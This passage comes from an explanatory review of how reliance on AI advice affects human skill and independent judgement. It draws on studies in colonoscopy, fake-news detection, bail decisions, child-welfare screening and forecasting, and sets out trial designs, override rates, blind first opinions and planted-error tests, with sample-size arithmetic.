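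The Norwegian results are compatible with a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI's removal were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69. A loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though one half as large is possible, and the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian trial had no unexposed group either, which matters most for the less experienced doctors. Their last phase came on average almost a year and a half after the first, so they might have been expected to improve, and a failure to improve would not appear as a decline.

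Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years after an AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality scores in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with an AI, but they studied only six doctors in total.

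### Conversations about fake news

Researchers can control what people see in an experiment, but not in a hospital. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or made by an AI. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer, and had removed any items it got wrong.

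Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 points on average, but none of this gain carried over to new items. At the start of the last session, before any conversation that day, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. On new items given right after the conversations, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, a statistically significant drop.

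The first figure is the better measure of skill, although the abstract reports the second. It was measured after a two-week break, so it isn't affected by tiredness or by a habit, formed minutes earlier, of waiting for the chatbot's verdict. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependency or fatigue explains part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Judging by the first figure, people learned nothing measurable from four weeks of being corrected, and it is unclear whether the corrections did harm.

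Nearly all of the larger fall came from fake items. Someone who only becomes more willing to answer "real" will do worse on fake news and better on genuine news. Accuracy on genuine news didn't rise, so these people seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. It is hard to be sure the chatbot was responsible, because no group did the sessions without it. People who judge similar items for a month might get bored and careless anyway. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

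When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate on fakes during the conversation but more accurate on new fakes afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29 for later accuracy. This hints that a better chatbot might ask such questions, but Rani and colleagues tested many features of the conversations, so a few would look important by chance.

### Learning from the AI, including its mistakes

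There is better evidence that the way people use an AI affects what they retain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues review several experiments. In one by Bastani and colleagues, pupils with unrestricted access to an AI did much better in mathematics practice but then worse in an exam without it. Pupils whose AI was set up as a tutor also did better in practice, and the study found no difference in their exam results. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that the harm from unrestricted access is less certain when the analysis allows for the small number of separate groups of pupils. Lira and colleagues found that people who had practised writing with an AI wrote better without it. De Jong describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of chess players who could get feedback from an AI. Whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it.

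An average score can hide opposite changes on different kinds of case. In experiments by Vicente and colleagues, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also discuss, medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic error. When they later worked alone, they repeated the error but were slightly more accurate than other trainees on the kinds of case the AI had got right.

Suppose a trainee dermatologist takes an unaided test with 90 ordinary moles and 10 of a rare type that the clinic's AI always gets wrong. Before she starts using the AI, she is right on 80% of the ordinary moles and 60% of the rare ones, or 78 moles in all. After a period of using it, she is right on 84% and 20%, which again comes to about 78. Her total has barely changed, but she now gets most of the rare moles wrong even without the AI, which makes her much less useful as a check on it. An unaided test therefore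 needs plenty of cases that the AI gets wrong, with a separate score for those cases.

### Trials that allow for habit

Both colonoscopy studies relied on comparisons over time, because nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use the AI or go without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out how a trial could do better. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the algorithm. They define four effects, each a difference in average outcomes at a given time:

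- The global effect compares people who have had the AI for every decision so far with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect compares people who are using the AI for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had the AI all along with people who are using it for the first time.
- The skilling effect compares people who have had the AI until now, and have just lost it, with people who have never had it.

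The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative skilling effect is a loss of competence relative to people who were not exposed to the AI.

In many trials, a coin toss decides for each case whether the AI's output appears. This balances the cases well, but the results are wrong if people form habits. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more readily the more they have used it. Suppose the fully formed habit adds 20 percentage points to the chance that someone agrees with the AI. In a coin-toss trial, people have the AI only half the time, so they acquire half the habit, or 10 points. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, each additional point of agreement gains 0.9 points of accuracy and loses 0.1, a net gain of 0.8. The trial therefore understates the long-run benefit of full use by 8 points. It also overstates people's independence,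 because their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong will be 10 points lower under full use than in the trial.

A coin-toss trial can also overstate the AI's benefit. This happens if false alarms gradually lead people to ignore the AI, because people in the trial see fewer false alarms than they would under full use.

Loss of skill adds another error, which Wang and Baiocchi leave out of these models for simplicity. In a coin-toss trial, the people who decide cases without the AI also use it on other cases. If using it has made them worse at deciding alone, the trial will overstate the AI's benefit. In the Polish data, detection with the AI is 2.9 points higher than on AI-free days in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before the AI was introduced. Changes in the doctors could bias the first comparison, changes in the patients could bias the second, and no comparison in that study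 avoids both problems.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to different histories instead of assigning single cases. Some always have the AI, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Here is a schedule for three periods, with invented accuracy figures for the last one:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Accuracy in period 3 |
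|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | 86% |
| Never | – | – | – | 80% |
| Starts in period 2 | – | AI | AI | 87% |
| Starts in period 3 | – | – | AI | 88% |
| Stops in period 2 | AI | – | – | 78% |
| Stops in period 3 | AI | AI | – | 75% |

In period 3, the global effect is 86 − 80 = 6 points. The immediate effect is 88 − 80 = 8, and the habituation effect is 86 − 88 = −2. The AI helps, but it helps less as people get used to it, either because they start to follow its mistakes or because they start to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. The skilling effect is 75 − 80 = −5, so people who have just lost the AI do worse than people who never had it.

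Wang and Baiocchi's schedule would also supply data on whether competence recovers after people stop using the AI, which the Polish study left open. The group that stopped in period 2 has had a whole period without the AI and is only two points behind the group that never had it. Wang and Baiocchi don't define an effect for recovery, however.

In the simulations of the habit model, the stepped trial estimates the average global effect more accurately than the coin-toss trial only with more than about 175 decision-makers if the habit is worth 20 points, or nearly 3,700 if it is worth 5. An employer who only wants to know about lost skill could use just two of the six groups, the one that never has the AI and the one that loses it in the last period. Both designs assume that colleagues don't influence one another and that the AI gives a single fixed recommendation, so they don't suit chatbots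 that adapt to the user.

### Skill, effort and self-knowledge

People can score poorly without AI because they have lost a skill or because they are making less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. If so, "deskilling" is the wrong word for what happened in Poland, because those doctors could still find adenomas but weren't looking as hard. Reduced effort would also fit the Norwegian results, since effort can return much faster than skill. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

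Repeating the unaided test with a strong reason to try can separate lost effort from lost skill, because only people who have lost effort will recover. A hospital could show its doctors recorded colonoscopies with known adenomas, tell them that the AI is off and that the results count, and compare their scores with their detection rate in routine unaided work. It would also need to test doctors who had never used the AI, because a reward can make almost anyone do better, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

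People can also become worse at judging their own ability. De Jong describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their accuracy. Something similar may have happened in the fake-news experiment. Eighteen of the 67 participants at first doubted that the chatbot was teaching them anything but later said it had, while the whole group's accuracy fell. Someone who misjudges their ability may be as skilled as before but will not know when to ask for help or when to overrule the AI.

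To test for this, researchers have to ask people, before showing them their results, how many answers they think they got right. The figures below show how each kind of loss, on its own, might affect a dermatologist's scores.

| | Ordinary unaided test | Unaided test with a reward for accuracy | Her estimate of her score on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI | 80% | 84% | 80% |
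| Lost skill | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Lost effort | 68% | 84% | 68% |
| Lost awareness of her accuracy | 80% | 84% | 92% |

People have to estimate how well they would do without the AI. A dermatologist asked about her accuracy with the AI may correctly answer 90% without knowing that it would be only 68% on her own.

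## Measuring independence in everyday work

Most workplaces keep a record of what the AI recommended, what people decided and sometimes what happened afterwards, but not of what people would have decided alone. The main difficulty with such records is that people and an AI can converge because both are getting closer to the truth. Suppose a group of forecasters gives a merger a 40% chance of going through, while an AI gives it 80%. Three months later the group has moved to 55%, and the merger eventually goes through. The forecasters may have followed the AI, or they may have read encouraging news and would have reached 55% without the AI.

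### The pull of the AI and the pull of the truth

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tries to separate these two explanations with data from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one community forecast for each question. ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 gave the public easy access to a large language model. The study therefore uses 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the launch, and compares the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the end of January 2023. It defines three quantities for each question:

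- the shift is the later community forecast minus the earlier one;
- the pull of the outcome is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) minus the earlier forecast;
- the pull of the AI is the AI's forecast minus the earlier forecast.

For the merger, these are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.40. A regression then estimates how much each pull contributes to the shift:

shift = β₀ + β₁ × (pull of the outcome) + β₂ × (pull of the AI) + error

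This can work because the AI is sometimes wrong. If it gives a merger an 80% chance of going through and the merger then collapses, a community that raised its forecast towards the AI's moved away from the truth.

The shift and the pull of the AI had a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007), which by itself looks like influence. The regression gives a different picture:

| | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
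|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of the outcome (β₁) | 0.061 | 0.014 | below 0.001 |
| Pull of the AI (β₂) | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.36 |

The community moved about 6% of the way towards what eventually happened. It may also have moved about 2% of the way towards the AI, but chance could easily produce a figure that small.

With 179 questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of 0.023. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but its standard error implies about 1,300, because a standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Low power matters less for large influences. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the community probably didn't move more than about 7% of the way towards the AI, whereas the three house appraisers moved 50%.

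Individual forecasters could still have copied a chatbot without it showing, because the community forecast is a kind of median and hardly moves if a few people change their answers. These forecasters had little reason to copy, since the community's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best AI model in the study. The AI forecasts also came from models such as GPT-4o, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023. The study's three models made similar errors (an average correlation of 0.77), so an earlier chatbot might have made similar errors too, but this is a guess. The training data for some of the models probably also included the answers. In those cases the AI forecast would track the outcome, and the regression can't separate the effects of the two.

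The paper also reports that the variance of community forecasts didn't change (p = 0.94). That test compares forecasts of different questions, so it doesn't measure how much forecasters differ on the same question. Forecasters could all have agreed with each other on every question without changing the variance that the paper measured.

The researcher also compared people's average errors on five topics with the models' errors on the same topics. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was 0.87, presumably because the models had learned from human writing. For later questions it was −0.28, but with only five topics the change could easily be due to chance. An organisation that finds its staff making the same kinds of mistake as its AI should therefore check whether staff made those mistakes before the AI arrived.

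### A court that withheld the score at random

Random variation in who sees the advice does the job better than a regression, because nobody has to guess which news people read. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyse a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or to release them on a signature alone. A points score based on age and criminal history, the Public Safety Assessment, leads to a recommendation for one or the other. The researchers calculated the recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only a random half. The counts they report give these figures:

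| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required bail when the recommendation was bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge required bail when the recommendation was release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge required bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the 75.5% agreement in the right-hand column would therefore have happened anyway, but a court with only that column might worry that the judge was deferring. The recommendation made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so the overall bail rate hardly changed, and a court that tracked only that rate would have missed this influence.

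Measuring accuracy is harder. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done after release on a signature. Random assignment gets round this. Suppose that in one group of 1,000 cases, without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 people who stay out of trouble and 190 who commit a new crime. In another 1,000, with the recommendation, the figures are 580 and 170. Wrongful releases have fallen by 20. Unnecessary bail has fallen by 20 too, because random assignment makes the number of people who would have behaved well about the same in both groups, and the judge released 20 more of them. The judge therefore makes 40 fewer errors, although nobody knows how many of the 250 people with bail in each group would have offended. (The recommendation must affect people's behaviour only through the decision. A judge who tells someone their score might break that condition.)

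In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. The judge therefore lost a little causal independence to recommendations that were no better, with no measurable gain in accuracy. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The same judge also decided cases with and without the recommendation, so habits formed in one group of cases could carry over to the other, as in the coin-toss trials that Wang and Baiocchi criticise.

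Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk scores and find little sign of over-reliance. In one study they describe, the recommendations' influence on sentencing in Virginia faded over time. This is reassuring about judges, but most of these tools give simple statistical scores without an argument. A chatbot that writes a persuasive paragraph about each defendant might have more influence.

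### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

Accidents can produce wrong advice that nobody would dare to give on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. Because of a software fault, the tool sometimes read parts of a family's history as zero and showed the wrong score.

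De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls before and after its arrival, but among calls that deserved a flag the share rose from 58% to 71%. They also seem to have noticed many of its mistakes:

| What the screen showed | Share of calls investigated |
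|---|---|
| A mandatory flag (all such calls) | 66% |
| A mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Any other score of 11–15 | about 30% |

The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags was wider than nine points. Workers were about as likely to investigate a call that deserved a flag even when the screen showed a score more than 12 points too low. Their suspicions were usually well founded. Among investigated calls with scores of 11–15, the county provided services to the family in more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others.

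"Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have shown, which may also have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Workers would have investigated some of those calls without a flag, but nobody knows how many, so 57% is not a rate of over-reliance.

The errors were also unusually easy to catch, because the fault hid facts that workers could look up in the county's database, and workers had also heard the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both this access and the workers' experience of deciding without a score mattered. They ask whether people hired after the county adopted the tool would do as well, which an unaided test could help answer. They also suggest that the tool's lack of explanations may have helped, since a neat summary of the family's history might have stopped workers from reading the history itself.

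### Override rates

Many organisations already count overrides, the cases where a person decides against the AI's recommendation, but the override rate is hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that staff are catching errors or rejecting good advice, and a low rate may mean that they are copying the AI or reaching the same answers as a good AI by themselves.

Even a change in the override rate can mislead. Suppose staff never look at the AI's output and are right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. If the AI is right on 80%, and its errors are independent of theirs, they will disagree with it on 26% of cases. If an update makes the AI right on 95%, they will disagree on 14%. A manager who sees the override rate fall by almost half might suspect that staff are deferring more, even though they still never look at the AI's output.

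Counting overrides doesn't separate good ones from bad ones, and their quality differs from person to person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they overrode. These judges were less willing to release people who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, which told them little about the risk. In the Virginia study, when judges departed from the recommendation, they tended to give black defendants longer sentences.

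The override rate is more useful once an organisation knows how often its AI is wrong. If the AI errs on 5% of yes-or-no cases and staff override it on 1%, they have caught at most a fifth of its errors, since they can't correct a recommendation without going against it. The organisation can calculate this upper limit on how well staff check without knowing their first opinions. A high override rate doesn't set a matching lower limit, because staff may have overridden only correct recommendations.

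### Blind first opinions and withheld advice

To learn more, an organisation has to hide the AI's output some of the time. Its software could pick one case in 20 at random and hide the recommendation until the person has recorded a first opinion, which measures such as RAIR and RSR require. The person still sees the recommendation before making a final decision, so the patient or customer gets whatever benefit the AI offers. The main drawback is that each sampled case takes a little longer.

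The software has to choose the blind cases, because staff would probably pick the easy ones. It also has to hide every sign of the AI's assessment. For example, if a hospital's AI moves suspicious scans to the top of the list, a radiologist can infer its assessment from a scan's position before opening it. Published examples of blind sampling in routine work seem to be rare.

Withholding the advice altogether, as in Dane County, is closer to ordinary conditions, because nobody has a recorded first opinion to defend. But if an AI's advice raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, withholding it on 500 cases will lead to about 50 extra mistakes. An organisation can defend this when nobody knows whether the advice helps, but much less easily once it clearly does. Withholding also needs many cases, because it compares different cases instead of two decisions on the same case. The Dane County trial used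 nearly 1,900 cases and still had a margin of error of about four points on the change in agreement.

In return, the organisation may learn when the advice is worth showing. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the judge should see the recommendation only when several of the risk scores were high, but that this would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

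### Planted errors

When an AI is good, a random sample of cases contains few of its mistakes. Airport security has a similar problem, since a screener may look at bags for years without seeing a real bomb. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, airports typically use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of prohibited items into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener reports the item, so the airport can measure how often its staff detect these items during ordinary shifts.

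Threat image projection inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags to test whether airport screeners notice them, but it doesn't test whether screeners resist bad advice. An airport whose screeners work with an AI could test for over-reliance by having the AI mark some of these bags as safe and showing no AI verdict on others. If screeners find 85% of the weapons when no verdict is shown but only 60% when the AI has marked the bag as safe, the wrong verdict lowers detection by 25 percentage points. Without the bags that show no verdict, the airport couldn't tell whether screeners missed a weapon because they relied on the AI or would have missed it anyway.

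Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a similar comparison made away from the ward, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about each patient. Participants performed better if they gave higher ratings to emergencies and lower ratings to other patients. They worked without AI, with an AI's prediction of an emergency, with the AI's notes on the relevant data, or with both.

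*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that people who saw the AI's predictions did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well the ratings separate emergencies from other patients. Suppose nurses without AI rate emergencies three points higher on average than other patients. A 100% fall means they rate both groups the same, and a 120% fall means they rate emergencies 0.6 points lower.

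If predictions were only of these two kinds, with a typical gain of 60% and a typical loss of 110%, nurses would do better on average with the AI as long as it misled them less than about 35% of the time. A hospital that looked only at average performance would probably approve the AI. The AI's notes, some of which pointed away from its wrong predictions, made very little difference. Participants had often handled these same cases easily without AI, so they didn't simply find them hard. But nearly all the participants were students, and they had no patient to examine.

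An AI's explanations may themselves do harm. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. An organisation whose AI explains its recommendations should therefore give each planted error a plausible explanation, because people may find a wrong recommendation easier to reject without one.

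### How many errors an organisation needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its doctors follow the AI when it is wrong. If the true follow rate is f, the number of wrong recommendations needed to estimate it within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / m²

The least favourable case is f = 0.5. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is then 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96. If the AI errs on 2% of cases, 96 errors take 4,800 cases to arise by themselves. Greater precision is expensive:

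| What the hospital wants to know | Wrong recommendations needed | Cases needed if the AI errs on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| The follow rate, within 10 points | 96 | 4,800 |
| The follow rate, within 5 points | 384 | 19,200 |
| Whether the rate has risen from 50% to 60% (80% chance of detecting it) | about 390 in each period | about 19,500 in each period |

The last row matters most for anyone worried about a gradual loss of independence. A department with 5,000 cases a year can roughly estimate its follow rate from one year's errors, but detecting a 10-point rise would take nearly eight years of cases, about four before the change and four after.

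Measures that depend on first opinions need even more cases. RSR counts only the AI errors on which the doctor was right at first. If that is 60% of them, the hospital needs 160 errors to get 96 that count. At an AI error rate of 2%, that takes 8,000 cases with first opinions. If the hospital collects first opinions on one case in 20, it needs 160,000 cases in total. Blind sampling alone can therefore measure how often doctors change their minds, but usually not how they respond to the rare mistakes of a good AI.

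The formula also assumes that every decision is independent of the others. If eight doctors each face 12 wrong recommendations, and any two decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the 96 decisions provide only as much evidence about doctors in general as roughly 46 independent decisions would. The margin grows from 10 points to about 14.

Planting errors saves less time than one might expect. If the hospital plants two errors in every 100 cases, it still needs 4,800 cases to collect 96 planted errors, and its doctors now see an AI that is wrong about 4% of the time instead of 2%. If it plants ten in every 100, it needs only 960 cases, but the AI they see is wrong about 12% of the time. Doctors will probably learn to trust it less, and the hospital will have measured how they treat a worse AI than the one it owns. Planting does let the hospital know immediately which recommendations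 were wrong and choose which kinds of error to test.

### Keeping planted errors safe and believable

A planted error can hurt someone if nobody removes it in time. If doctors follow 60% of 96 planted errors on real patients, the hospital has to catch about 58 wrong decisions before anybody acts on them. An airport can tell a screener that the gun was not real as soon as she responds, but a doctor may have spoken to the patient before learning of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of wrong scores on the child-welfare hotline would not have been ethically feasible.

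Old cases avoid most of this danger. A hospital can put scans with confirmed diagnoses back into the radiologists' queue under new names, with a wrong recommendation attached. The patient has already been treated, whatever the radiologist decides. This works for scans, loan applications and insurance claims, where the whole case fits in a file. For a patient in the room or a caller on the line, a simulated case outside working hours may be the best available test. Studying people and AI together is also slow and expensive compared with an automated test of the AI alone, and takes considerable expertise, as the researchers who tested the nurses acknowledge in AI Frontiers.

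Staff will learn to recognise tests that look different from real work. An old scan may come from a machine that the hospital has since replaced, or an invented error may be too crude for the AI to have made. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposes an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration to find out whether airport screeners thought the inserted images were as realistic as actual threats, and whether they performed similarly on both.

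A hospital can make the same comparison with its AI. If doctors follow 20% of planted errors but 60% of the AI's own errors, the planted ones are too easy to spot, and the 20% can't be used to estimate how often doctors follow errors in ordinary work. The best way to get believable errors is to reuse cases the AI got wrong, with the recommendations it gave, so the hospital doesn't have to invent any.

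Staff should probably know that tests take place, though not which cases are tests. People who discover secret tests may stop trusting both the AI and their employer. But doctors who expect planted errors are likely to check every recommendation more carefully. That is good for patients, and it may be a reason to run the tests even if nobody needs the data. The follow rate is therefore probably lower at a hospital with announced tests than at one without them, so the second hospital shouldn't assume that its own rate is as low.

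### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods except counting overrides and measuring changes in agreement require known outcomes, which the hotline never has for families it doesn't investigate. For families it does investigate, the county's later decision to provide services is a partial substitute, but the people who make that decision may share the hotline workers' assumptions.

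An organisation can ask a panel of experts for the right answer in a sample of cases. The panel must not see the AI's output, or its answers will also move towards the AI's, and people who defer to the AI will look accurate. Randomly withholding the AI's recommendation, as in Dane County, is another way to avoid this problem.

An organisation that plants errors by reversing an AI's recommendations needs to know which of the originals were right, because reversing a wrong recommendation makes it correct. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of loan applications and a bank reverses its advice on 100 of them without knowing the outcomes. About 20 of the "errors" will be correct advice, and the bank will record a loan officer who accepts those 20 as over-reliant even though she judged them well.
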